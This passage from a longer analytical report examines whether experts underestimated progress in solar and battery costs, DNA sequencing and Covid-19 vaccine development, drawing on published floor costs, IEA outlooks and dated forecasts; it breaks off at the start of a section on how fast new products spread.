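A floor cost acts on the price directly. In a common version, the experience curve applies only to the part of the cost above the floor:

*c* = *F* + (*c*₀ − *F*)(*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵇ

where *c*₀ is the starting cost, *F* the floor, *x*/*x*₀ the growth in cumulative production and *b* the strength of the learning effect. Suppose a system costs $4,000 per kilowatt, the floor is $2,500 and learning takes off 20% per doubling. The first doubling then lowers the cost by $300, or 7.5%, instead of $800. After four doublings the system costs about $3,110, whereas it would cost $1,640 without a floor. So a floor slows the fall in price long before the price gets near it.

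These caps and floors can raise the projected price of solar above what the experience curve alone would give, but they can never lower it. A cap that is too loose has no effect because the model never reaches it, while a cap that is too tight makes the model build less solar, which keeps solar more expensive. So a modeller who chooses the numbers without bias, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, will still get projections that are too pessimistic on average.

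Way and colleagues call overly strong constraints "likely an important reason" for the bad projections. They did not rerun the models without the constraints, but they suggest that others try softening them. A few modelling teams have varied their own floor costs, and their results changed a lot. This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between 2.6% and 15% the constraints explain.

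### Floor costs that the market broke

Way and colleagues collected 22 floor costs for solar systems from papers published between 1997 and 2020 and set them beside actual costs. Here are seven of them, in 2020 dollars per kilowatt:

| Model | Published | Floor cost | Average actual cost in that year | When the average fell below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESSAGE | 1997 | 1,784 | 17,038 | 2016 |
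| POLES | 2000 | 2,498 | 13,465 | 2013 or 2014 |
| MERGE-ETL | 2005 | 1,465 | 10,131 | 2017 |
| TIMES-G5 | 2009 | 3,123 | 5,112 | 2012 |
| IMACLIM | 2012 | 1,274 | 3,021 | 2018 |
| POLES | 2014 | 2,626 | 2,393 | 2013 or 2014 |
| GCAM | 2017 | 1,995 | 1,432 | 2015 |

By 2020 the world average cost had fallen to $883, below ten of the 22 floors. The cheapest 5% of systems cost $572 or less, below another seven. The GCAM floor was already two years out of date when it was published.

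The older floors were less conservative than they look now. In 1997 the MESSAGE modellers allowed the cost to fall by almost 90%, and it took nineteen years for actual costs to fall below their floor. Costs fell below the 2009 floor of $3,123 after only three years. Modellers also kept lowering their floors as prices fell. The POLES team had lowered its floor to $675 by 2018, and one 2017 REMIND paper used $245.

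Even models with low cost floors projected slow declines. In 2011 the REMIND team used a floor of $853, slightly below the $883 that an average system cost in 2020, so the floor did not rule out the actual price. But in a later paper the same team let costs approach the floor only gradually, as in the formula above. If the 2011 version worked the same way, the part of the cost above the floor would have had to shrink more than a hundredfold for the total to fall from $4,010 to $883.

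Way and colleagues looked for evidence behind the chosen values and found hardly any. In one paper, the modellers say they relied on their own expert judgement. Modellers often justify the values by saying that learning slows down as a technology matures, but Way and colleagues found no sign of this in a database of more than 100 technologies. Others argue that some parts of a solar installation, such as the electronics that convert its current, cannot get much cheaper, but those electronics have been getting cheaper too. The argument is stronger where a raw material is the main cost, as with coal plants, which have to buy coal, and fuel made from crops, which competes with food for land.

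### The International Energy Agency's flat lines

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments of mostly rich countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, publishes the most widely used energy projections in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compares these projections with the number of solar panels actually installed each year. Installations rose steeply, but almost every new outlook started from the higher level the market had reached and then projected nearly no growth in yearly installations.

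In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey tried to work out why by comparing the agency's scenarios in its 2017 and 2018 outlooks. The New Policies Scenario, which Hoekstra's chart uses, assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. In the 2017 outlook, yearly installations in 2040 were almost twice as high in this scenario as in one where the policies lapsed (about one and a half times as high in the 2018 outlook). A scenario with much stronger climate policies roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main cause of solar growth, and perhaps the only one, which implies that growth stops when policy stops getting stronger.

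The flat line conflicts with the experience curve. The world had about 500 gigawatts (GW, a million kilowatts) of solar capacity at the end of 2018. The flat line implied adding roughly 100 GW a year for the next two decades, which would have brought the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. At the cost reduction of 20–25% per doubling that Koomey gives for solar panels, they would have become 40–49% cheaper. It is hard to see why annual installations would stay flat while prices fell that much.

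Koomey suspected that the agency's model had built-in limits on the share of solar and wind, but he did not show this. He suspected it because of a 2001 study in which he and his colleagues examined the US government's main energy model. They found what he remembers as three layers of arbitrary limits, which held back wind power even under a high carbon tax.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland later helped review every outlook from 1993 to 2022. In a column for the trade publication pv magazine, they report that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it badly underestimated renewable electricity, above all solar. Way and colleagues likewise find that both the IEA and the integrated assessment models did better on coal, oil and gas, which change slowly. The LUT researchers think the agency's scenarios assume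 too little use of batteries and of fuels made from electricity, both of which would let a power system absorb more solar power. They have long argued for energy systems that run entirely on renewables, and their own projections are far above most others.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen under a given set of policies, so it has not failed if governments later adopt stronger ones. This defence is reasonable in principle. Germany, China and other countries did spend heavily on solar, and an agency that guessed at laws nobody had proposed would have trouble with its member governments.

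The defence works better for the number of panels than for their price. If governments buy more panels than a scenario assumes, costs should fall faster too, so a fair test uses the scenarios with the strongest policies. Way and colleagues did this by taking the IEA and model scenarios with the largest cost reductions, and even in these, projected costs stayed well above the actual cost of solar electricity.

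Solar installations also grew much faster than the IEA projected. According to the LUT column, the highest yearly figure in any IEA outlook up to 2022 was 657 GW, which was projected for 2040 in a scenario that reaches net-zero emissions by mid-century. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025, as pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports, while the IEA counted 634 GW. In three years, the market passed or came close to the level that the IEA's most ambitious scenario had put eighteen years away, even though governments had not adopted anything like the policies in that scenario.

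The agency also publishes real forecasts for the next few years, and the defence does not apply to those. In May 2021 it expected 145 GW of new solar capacity that year and 162 GW in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). SolarPower Europe's growth figures imply about 244 GW for 2022, about 50% more than the forecast. Some of the gap may arise because some statistics measure the output of the panels and others the smaller output that reaches the grid, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

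Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar's growth, even though their customers pay for accuracy and they can't defend their numbers as mere scenarios. PV Tech lists two examples from 2019. The research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install between 124 and 157 GW in 2021, and by February 2021 it had raised this to between 160 and 209 GW. It admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 595 GW in 2024 by SolarPower Europe's count, nearly five times the peak Wood Mackenzie had forecast.

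Many firms made the same mistake, so caps in one agency's model are unlikely to have caused all of it. Forecasters who add up only the projects and subsidies they already know about will miss the ones that lower prices later bring about. Policy also changes abruptly. When the United States extended a tax credit for two years at the end of 2020, Wood Mackenzie raised its US forecast for 2021–2024 by 17%.

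### Batteries

The price of lithium-ion batteries fell in a similar way. BloombergNEF surveys battery pack prices each year, mostly for electric vehicles. Its 2020 survey found that the average price had fallen 89% after inflation, from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $137 in 2020, or about 20% a year.

At the start of that decade, a US National Research Council report on plug-in hybrid cars, *Transitions to Alternative Transportation Technologies* (2010), projected that pack costs would fall by about 35% by 2020 and more slowly after that, with little potential for dramatic reductions. A 35% fall over ten years is 4.2% a year, so the actual rate was almost five times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, because the report covered the small packs in hybrids, which cost more per kilowatt-hour than the large ones in fully electric cars. But other forecasts also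 underestimated how fast costs would fall. In *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles* (2015), Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson reviewed more than 80 cost estimates and found that the industry average had fallen by about 14% a year between 2007 and 2014, to around $410 per kilowatt-hour. The leading manufacturers' costs were already about $300, lower than most of the literature had expected.

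Forecasters were wrong partly because they looked at too short a history. Battery packs for cars were a new product in 2010, but Sony had sold lithium-ion cells since 1991, and laptop and phone makers had bought them in huge numbers. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik combined scattered price records in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021). They estimate that the price of cells per unit of energy stored fell by 13% a year from 1992 to 2016, and by 20% with each doubling of cumulative market size (24% for cylindrical cells alone).

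Ziegler and Trancik also argue that price per kilowatt-hour misses part of the progress. Makers of portable devices wanted batteries that were small as well as cheap, and manufacturers put much of their effort into storing more energy in the same volume. Counting this improvement raises the estimated yearly decline from 13% to 17%, and the decline per doubling from 20% to 27%. Batteries for power grids can be bulky, so their makers can concentrate on cost, and Ziegler and Trancik suggest that the prices of these batteries might fall even faster.

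The 20% looks less surprising against the longer record. Way and colleagues show that car packs began the decade far more expensive than the general trend for lithium-ion cells and had reached it by 2020, so some of the fall was a new product catching up with an older one. Someone who used the 13% trend to forecast pack prices would still have been too cautious, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of almost 5.

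In 2022 the average price of a battery pack rose by 7% after inflation, to $151, because demand for electric cars had outgrown the supply of lithium and other battery metals. It was the first increase since BloombergNEF's series began in 2010. The rise also surprised forecasters who had learned to expect rapid falls. At the end of 2020, BloombergNEF expected an average of $101 in 2023, but the actual figure was $139. Prices then dropped to $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025. From 2020 to 2025 they fell by roughly 9% a year after inflation, less than half the rate of the previous decade.

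### How far these were broken limits

The solar claims are unusually well documented. Modellers published their floor costs as numbers in dated papers, and the IEA publishes its outlooks every year, so nobody has to rely on memories of what experts thought.

The consensus that costs would fall slowly was strong among people who built large energy models, but weaker among those who studied technology prices. Nine modelling teams, the IEA and the main commercial firms all underestimated how fast costs would fall. Some researchers, however, extended the past trend. Way and colleagues mention a forecast published in 2010, based on an experience curve, that came much closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any model or IEA projection of its time.

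The claims differ most in what they ruled out. A floor cost is a stated limit on how low the price can go, so when the market price falls below it, this shows that the modellers misjudged how cheap solar could get, and only indirectly that they misjudged how fast. The 2,905 projections are about speed, but they are best read as central estimates under different policies. Wood Mackenzie's forecast of a plateau and the National Research Council's doubt about dramatic reductions are closer to claims about what could happen, though neither said that large reductions were impossible.

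This case is strong because the errors were so large. Solar costs fell 5.8 times as fast as projected, and battery costs fell 4.7 times as fast as the council projected. Way and colleagues put the long-run decline in solar costs at around 10% a year. At that rate, the cost of a system would have fallen 65% over the decade. It actually fell 80%, while the average projection was 23%. Most of the error came from expecting solar costs to fall much more slowly than they had for decades.

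### The slowdown of 2026

In 2026 solar forecasts began to prove too high rather than too low. SolarPower Europe found that growth in yearly installations had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW for 2026, a drop of 14%. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it expected in August. *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) reports that the November cut was BloombergNEF's third of the year. SolarPower Europe had forecast a smaller fall, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe.

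Analysts disagree on how unusual the fall in solar additions expected in 2026 would be. SolarPower Europe calls it the first contraction in over two decades, while GlobalData dates the last one to 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). Even the amount added in 2025 is uncertain. The IEA put it at 605 GW in April, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and at 634 GW in November.

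China accounts for most of the fall. It installed 383 GW in 2025, and BloombergNEF expects it to install 243 GW in 2026. Since a reform in 2025, Chinese solar and wind producers have had to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF also thinks several large markets are approaching saturation. Solar panels all produce at midday, so adding more lowers the price of midday power and means grid operators have to switch some off more often.

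The IEA had started to lower its expectations a year earlier, in October 2025, when it cut its forecast of new renewable capacity for 2025–2030 by 5%, or 248 GW (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). Solar made up more than 70% of the cut, mainly because of policy changes in China and the United States. Even so, the agency expected yearly solar installations to dip only slightly between 2026 and 2028 and to approach 700 GW in 2030. Its forecast for 2030 is now 632 GW, and BloombergNEF's is 658 GW. The IEA expects 3.6 terawatts (TW, a thousand GW) of new solar in 2026–2031, the same total it had expected a year earlier for 2025–2030 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026).

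The agency is again projecting flat installations, and this time it may be right. Its 2025 outlook had yearly installations stalling at about the 2024 level under current policies, mainly because power systems would struggle to absorb more solar, as pv magazine reports. In early November 2026, just as the agency was cutting its forecast again, *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) presented a new book about how consistently the agency had underestimated solar. The forecast and the criticism can both be correct. An agency that projects a plateau every year will be right in the year when growth finally stops, but that is little evidence that its method is good. Still, the present obstacles, crowded grids and worthless midday power, are exactly what modellers meant their deployment caps to represent, so the caps may have described a real limit but placed it far too low. Even the reduced figure for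 2026 is more than four times the peak that Wood Mackenzie had expected.

Experts still make claims like this. De l'Epine (2026), who works on market statistics for an IEA solar research programme, said in an April presentation that the world cannot reach 1 TW of new solar a year until other markets, such as Africa and Latin America, develop. The LUT researchers expect the world to reach 1 TW a year by 2030, and perhaps 3 TW during the 2030s. The latest forecasts for 2030 are about a third below 1 TW.

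The slump in installations doesn't mean panels have stopped getting cheaper. Joule Post reports that American panel prices rose by 35% in three months, but that was ahead of new import restrictions on 4 December 2026, and European prices were falling at the same time.

### Falling solar costs and a floor for wind

The newest long-range forecast comes from two researchers at Oxford, one of whom, Doyne Farmer, also worked on the study by Way and colleagues. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs in more than 60 countries each. They break the cost of electricity into parts:

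cost per kilowatt-hour = (*I* × *C* + *O*) / *Y*

Here *I* is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, *C* the share of that cost investors must recover each year, *O* the yearly upkeep cost and *Y* the electricity the kilowatt produces in a year. They then split *I* into the cost of the main equipment (the panels or the turbine) and the cost of everything else, such as foundations, cables, labour and permits.

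For solar, both parts of *I* have become cheaper by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become cheaper by 4% a year, but the other costs have not fallen at all. If turbines start as half of a wind farm's cost, a 4% yearly fall in their price takes 17 years to lower the total by a quarter, and can never lower it by more than half. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines got cheaper per kilowatt partly by getting bigger, and that bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and installing them has become routine.

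They forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. Solar power would cost about $8 in 2050, a fall of about 6% a year from the $57 that Way and colleagues used for 2020. The solar forecast assumes that costs fall at a steady rate however many panels people install. If costs depend on cumulative production instead, solar would cost $12–15 in 2050, because growth in installation has to slow at some point. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

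The forecasts leave out the batteries and other storage that a power system needs when much of its electricity comes from the sun and wind. They also assume that interest rates stay where they are. That is a large assumption because nearly all the costs of solar and wind power come at the beginning. Differences in the cost of capital explain about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries and two fifths for wind.

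Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. The two agree well for wind. For solar, 85% of the scenarios show higher costs than the median forecast, and some have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. The gap is much smaller than it used to be, and most of it disappears when they correct the scenarios' starting prices. In the current models, old data therefore seem to explain more of the gap than floors and caps do. This makes Way and colleagues' explanation less certain for the earlier projections too, because those also started from prices that were out of date by publication.

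Some people attribute cheap solar power mainly to Chinese factories, in which case the modellers might have been unlucky rather than wrong. Baumgärtner and Farmer reply that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels reached world markets in quantity, and only about ten times cheaper since. They credit China with half of that tenfold fall and conclude that it accounts for 0.05% of the total decline. This way of counting makes any recent contribution look tiny. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall is about 17% of a 10,000-fold fall, and China's share was much larger over the period that the 2,905 projections cover.

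The $35 for wind is also a floor cost. Unlike those who set the older floors, Baumgärtner and Farmer derived theirs from almost three decades of data on one part of the cost, and tested it by withholding the most recent years and predicting them from the rest. It would be too high if engineers found a cheaper way to install large turbines.

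## Did DNA sequencing and vaccine development outrun what experts thought possible?

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by an average of 44% a year between 2001 and 2022, compared with 15% a year for solar power in the 2010s. In 2020, drug companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, whereas the fastest earlier vaccine against a new target had taken more than four years. But the scientists who funded new sequencing machines had aimed for a fall in cost close to the one that followed, and the best-known official forecast for a vaccine was only a few months too slow.

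### Reading a genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Sequencing means working out their order. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases, too many to read in one go. Laboratories therefore break the DNA into small pieces, sequence each piece, and use a computer to fit these "reads" back together, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

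Reads contain errors and come from random places in the genome, so laboratories read each position several times. The average number of times is called the coverage. A genome of 3,000 million bases therefore costs

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

In October 2007, sequencing a million bases cost $397 and NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage, so a genome cost $7.1 million. By April 2008, a million bases cost $15, but the new machines needed thirtyfold coverage, so a genome cost $1.35 million.

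### The cost series

NHGRI has collected costs from the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the whole series up to May 2022:

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 35% |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 95% |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 72% |
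| January 2015 | $3,970 | 19% |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 69% in nine months |
| May 2022 | $562 | 11% |

NHGRI compares the series with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. A cost that halves every two years falls by 29% a year, and the cost of sequencing fell only slightly faster than that until 2007. Sequencing then became more than 900 times cheaper in four years. From late 2015 until 2019, the cost stayed between about $1,000 and $1,850, apart from one entry of $4,046 that is probably an error, because it doesn't match the cost per million bases. As of November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) had no figure later than 2022. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* lists the last value as $525 instead of $562.

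Most of these figures are estimates for genomes that nobody sequenced. Until 2009 the centres worked mainly on other organisms, and NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rates. Real projects lasted longer than one reporting period and could cost more than these estimates. The dog genome, published in 2005 and about the size of ours, cost roughly $30 million, while NHGRI's estimates for a human genome that year were $14–18 million.

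### From one fragment at a time to millions

Until 2007 the centres used a method that Frederick Sanger devised in the 1970s. It makes many copies of one DNA fragment but stops the copying at random points, so the copies end at every possible position. A coloured dye marks the last base of each copy. The machine then draws the copies through a thin tube, and a detector reads the colours as the copies arrive, shortest first. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, and the largest common machines had 96 tubes.

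The machines that replaced them fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface or to tiny beads. In each cycle, they add a base to the growing copy of every fragment, and a camera records all the fragments at once. One early version fitted 14 million beads into the area of a dime, according to the National Research Council's *The Genomic Revolution* (2006). Much of the cost of a cycle is the same regardless of the number of fragments, so engineers could lower the cost per base by packing fragments more densely.

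These machines produced much shorter reads, of 75–150 bases instead of 500–600, so a genome that took about 33 million reads with Sanger's method now took about 900 million. Short reads are hard to place, but by then laboratories could line them up against the human genome that scientists had finished in 2003. Having this reference helped make later genomes much cheaper to sequence than the first.

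The 35% yearly fall in sequencing costs before 2008 was therefore specific to one technology, and costs followed a different trend under the next. At the old rate, a genome would not have reached $1,000 until about 2028.

The switch from Sanger machines to newer ones looks more abrupt in NHGRI's cost series than it was. NHGRI counted only Sanger machines up to October 2007 and only the new ones from January 2008, although researchers had published the new methods in 2005. Francis Collins, then head of NHGRI, said in 2007 that a genome cost about $1 million, according to Health Imaging's *Genome sequencing opening door to personalized medicine* (2007). The institute's series listed the cost as $7 million or more throughout that year.

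It is less clear why progress then slowed, but one possible reason is weak competition. Machines from the American company Illumina soon dominated, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems. The 2015 drop came from a new Illumina product that used largely the same chemistry on many instruments at once.

### What the planners had predicted

At a workshop in 1985, scientists expected a human genome project to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) called for $200 million a year and an effort over "the next two decades". Its committee warned that the necessary technology did not yet exist, but thought the prospects of developing it were good. It advised against building large sequencing centres at first, and wanted projects that could each improve some part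 of the work five- to tenfold.

The US government planned for the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The project took less than thirteen years, from October 1990 to April 2003, and cost about $2.7 billion. By the end, a finished base cost less than 9 cents, compared with a goal of 25 cents. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Most of the money went to other work, such as maps, new technology and the genomes of other species.

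Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project, but mostly not because they thought it was impossible. In *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*, Elke Jordan, who set up the genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls a flood of letters from people who feared that a dull, repetitive project would take money from better research. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson add in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that some scientists doubted the schedule or the budget. All four worked on the project and wrote long after it had succeeded, and they don't report what schedule the doubters thought was realistic.

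The next target was a genome for $1,000. Collins (2003), in *Genomics*, called it one of his institute's "most audacious goals" for the coming decade. In February 2004, when a mammal's genome cost $10–50 million, NIH invited grant applications to pursue the target, as Anderson reported in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. Schloss, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, describes the plan as cutting the cost a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five.

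The first step, to $100,000, was due in 2009. A genome cost $108,065 in July of that year and $70,333 in October. The second step, to $1,000, came late. Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in 2014, but NHGRI's centres were still paying $4,000 or more, and their average did not drop below $1,000 until 2019. If the target is instead measured as a ten-thousandfold reduction from the early 2004 cost of $20–29 million, it was $2,000–2,900, and costs fell below that in 2015.

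Other forecasts were less accurate. Around 2000, Collins predicted that a genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030, according to the trade magazine GEN. That is close to what the pre-2008 trend implies, but by NHGRI's figures the cost fell below $1,000 eleven years earlier. In 2007 he expected the cost to reach $100,000 within about a year, which was slightly too early. According to the World Economic Forum's *How will gene sequencing transform medicine?* (2015), the backers of a $10 million prize for sequencing the genomes of 100 centenarians cancelled it in 2013 because costs were falling rapidly without it.

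The closest example of an expert claiming a limit on the speed of progress comes from a November 2005 workshop on the $1,000 genome. Shaying Zhao, a molecular biologist, said the target was "impossible with the current methods", and she was right that Sanger sequencing would never come near it. But she was only ruling out existing methods, and said in the same discussion that reaching the target would take a radical change. The geneticist Ron Davis thought $1,000 was technically feasible within ten years.

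Sequencing is therefore a poor example of a broken limit, despite having the fastest fall in cost of any case so far. The forecasts are public and dated, but none includes a maximum rate, and there is no sign of a consensus that costs had to fall slowly. The overrun is about 1.2 for the length of the Human Genome Project, 1.6 for Collins's prediction of 2030, and roughly 1 for the 2004 target. That target was a funded goal, and NIH helped meet it by funding early work on nearly all the sequencing technologies now on the market.

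### The $599 genome

In May 2026, the American company Human Longevity began offering a medical-grade genome with an AI interpretation for $599, according to LabCritics' *Human Longevity Drops a $599 Clinical-Grade Genome*. Another seller had announced the same price a week earlier. Makers of sequencing machines advertise much lower prices. The Chinese company MGI presented a $100 genome in 2020, and its American rival Ultima Genomics advertised one for $80 in 2025.

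The makers' figures usually cover only the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity, not the machine, the staff or the analysis. NHGRI's series includes labour, overheads and the price of the machines spread over three years, but it leaves out quality checks and the work of finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants. Human Longevity's $599 includes an interpretation, but it is a price, which may be above or below the company's costs. Neither the $80 nor the $599 can therefore be soundly compared with NHGRI's $562 for 2022. The first comparison would suggest that costs have been halving every year, and the second that they have risen slightly.

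### The forecasts for a Covid-19 vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. In February the head of the World Health Organization said a vaccine could be ready in eighteen months. On 2 March Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's research on infectious diseases, told President Trump at a televised meeting that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half.

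Many specialists thought even this was too hopeful. Paul Offit, who co-invented a rotavirus vaccine, told CNN that he had found Fauci's range "ridiculously optimistic". The *New York Times* warned in April that no entirely new vaccine had ever taken less than four years, and calculated that the usual process would deliver one in 2036. In July Kenneth Frazier, Merck's chief executive, said that people who promised a vaccine by the end of 2020 did the public a grave disservice. He noted that Merck's Ebola vaccine had taken more than five years.

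The mumps vaccine held the record for fastest development. Maurice Hilleman of Merck took a sample of the virus from his sick daughter in March 1963, and US regulators licensed his vaccine in December 1967, almost five years later.

Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December 2020, 327 days after the genome appeared. The United States followed on 11 December and authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later. (Russia and China had approved vaccines for some uses by August, before any large trial had results.)

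### How the developers saved time

People can finish a project sooner by shortening a step or by starting it before the previous step ends. Suppose a vaccine needs 18 months of trials and a factory that takes 24 months to build. Done one after the other, these take 42 months. If the company starts both on the same day, they take 24, although nobody works any faster. Companies normally wait for trial results before building the factory, because most vaccines fail in trials and a factory for a failed vaccine is a waste of money. Even when steps overlap, the project can't be shorter than its longest step.

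The first step, from the virus's genome to the first injection of a volunteer, became much shorter. It took researchers about 20 months after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but Moderna and NIH did it in 66 days for Covid-19. Moderna's vaccine consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries the instructions for one of the virus's proteins, and the production process is nearly the same whichever protein the company chooses. NIH scientists and their colleagues had also worked out years earlier, on a related virus, how to hold this protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. The 327 days don't include any of this earlier work.

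Regulatory review was also faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's request for emergency use, compared with its usual target of ten months for a full application. Staff had been reading the data as it came in.

Much of the remaining time saved came from overlapping the steps. Moderna injected its first volunteers before it knew whether the vaccine protected monkeys. Pfizer combined the three usual phases of human trials in a single plan so it could move from one to the next without stopping. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

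Governments took on much of the financial risk. The United States promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion in July 2020, but their vaccine worked poorly in older people and arrived about two years after the first COVID vaccines. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021. Pfizer itself bore most of its risk in the United States, because it took no American money for development and its contract paid only for doses delivered after authorisation.

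Some waiting was unavoidable. Pfizer's volunteers got their two doses three weeks apart and Moderna's four weeks apart, and the immune system needs a week or two to respond to the second. The FDA also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time.

The trials also could not finish until enough participants fell ill. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. In the final analysis, there were 162 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. If 0.4% of 20,000 people on placebo fall ill each month, 160 cases take two months to accumulate. At a tenth of that rate, they take twenty months. No company could avoid this step by spending more, but the severity of the epidemic made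 it short. Deliberately infecting volunteers, as some researchers proposed in March 2020, would have removed most of the wait, so the delay was partly an ethical choice.

### How large was the error?

The vaccine forecasts were public and dated, and some came close to stating a limit on what was possible. Offit and Frazier both said, in effect, that success by a certain date was not realistic. But experts disagreed. In June 2020, a team led from McGill University surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, who typically expected a vaccine for the general public in autumn 2021, or that summer at the soonest. The US government was aiming for January 2021. All American adults could get a vaccine by 19 April 2021.

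Vaccine development beat the official forecast by a small margin. Britain authorised a vaccine nine months after Fauci spoke, 1.3 times as fast as the quickest case he allowed for, or 1.1 times as fast if he was counting from January, when work on the vaccine began. Anyone who thought eighteen months was too optimistic was wrong by a factor of at least two. Development was about five times as fast as the mumps record, but that record was not a forecast, and most people who cited it knew that governments were spending far more than usual.

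The accuracy of Fauci's forecast also depends on what counts as having a vaccine. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021, nearly eighteen months after his remark and just inside his range. Distribution was slower than planned. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about three million had received a first dose by then.

The sceptics could also have chosen a faster precedent. In 2009 the FDA approved vaccines against a new strain of flu five months after doctors first detected it in the United States, because manufacturers could put the new strain into an existing product. Messenger RNA made developing a Covid-19 vaccine more like that case than like developing the mumps vaccine, though nobody could be sure of this in early 2020, when no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine. Optimists had also been badly wrong before.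 In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later no vaccine had worked well enough to license.

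## Do new products spread faster than experts expect?

Some very popular products spread much faster than forecasters had expected, and the usual example is the mobile phone in the United States. In *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, published in strategy+business, Daniel Gross concludes from such cases that experts "massively underestimate the growth potential inherent in new technologies". But historians of energy mostly find that adoption takes decades. The two views differ partly because they rest on different measurements, and partly because few people write about products that never caught on.

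### What counts as adoption?

How fast a product seems to spread depends on whether we count people who have tried it once, use it every day or have reorganised their work around it, and years may pass between these steps. For cars and other durable goods, it also depends on whether we count new sales or everything in use. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, give the example of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. After regulators required them, all new American cars had one within a year, but converters took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%. Most of the delay comes from how slowly drivers replace their cars. If they replace a fifteenth of them each year, a new kind of car that immediately accounts for all sales still needs seven and a half years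 to make up half the fleet.

Ownership doesn't show how much people use a product either. In Brazil, cars that can run on petrol or ethanol made up 90% of sales in 2009 but 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used on the roads.

The intensive margin is economists' term for how much a technology is used. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline calls, relative to national output, for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The curves look alike in shape, but they are shifted sideways for countries that got telephones later and downward for countries that use them less. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the delay from the difference in use for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

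The choice of measure can even change the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Telephone calls, for example, can keep growing after ownership has levelled off, because households that already have a telephone can make more calls every year. Effects on output may come later still, as with the factories that took decades to gain much from electricity.

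### Has adoption become faster?

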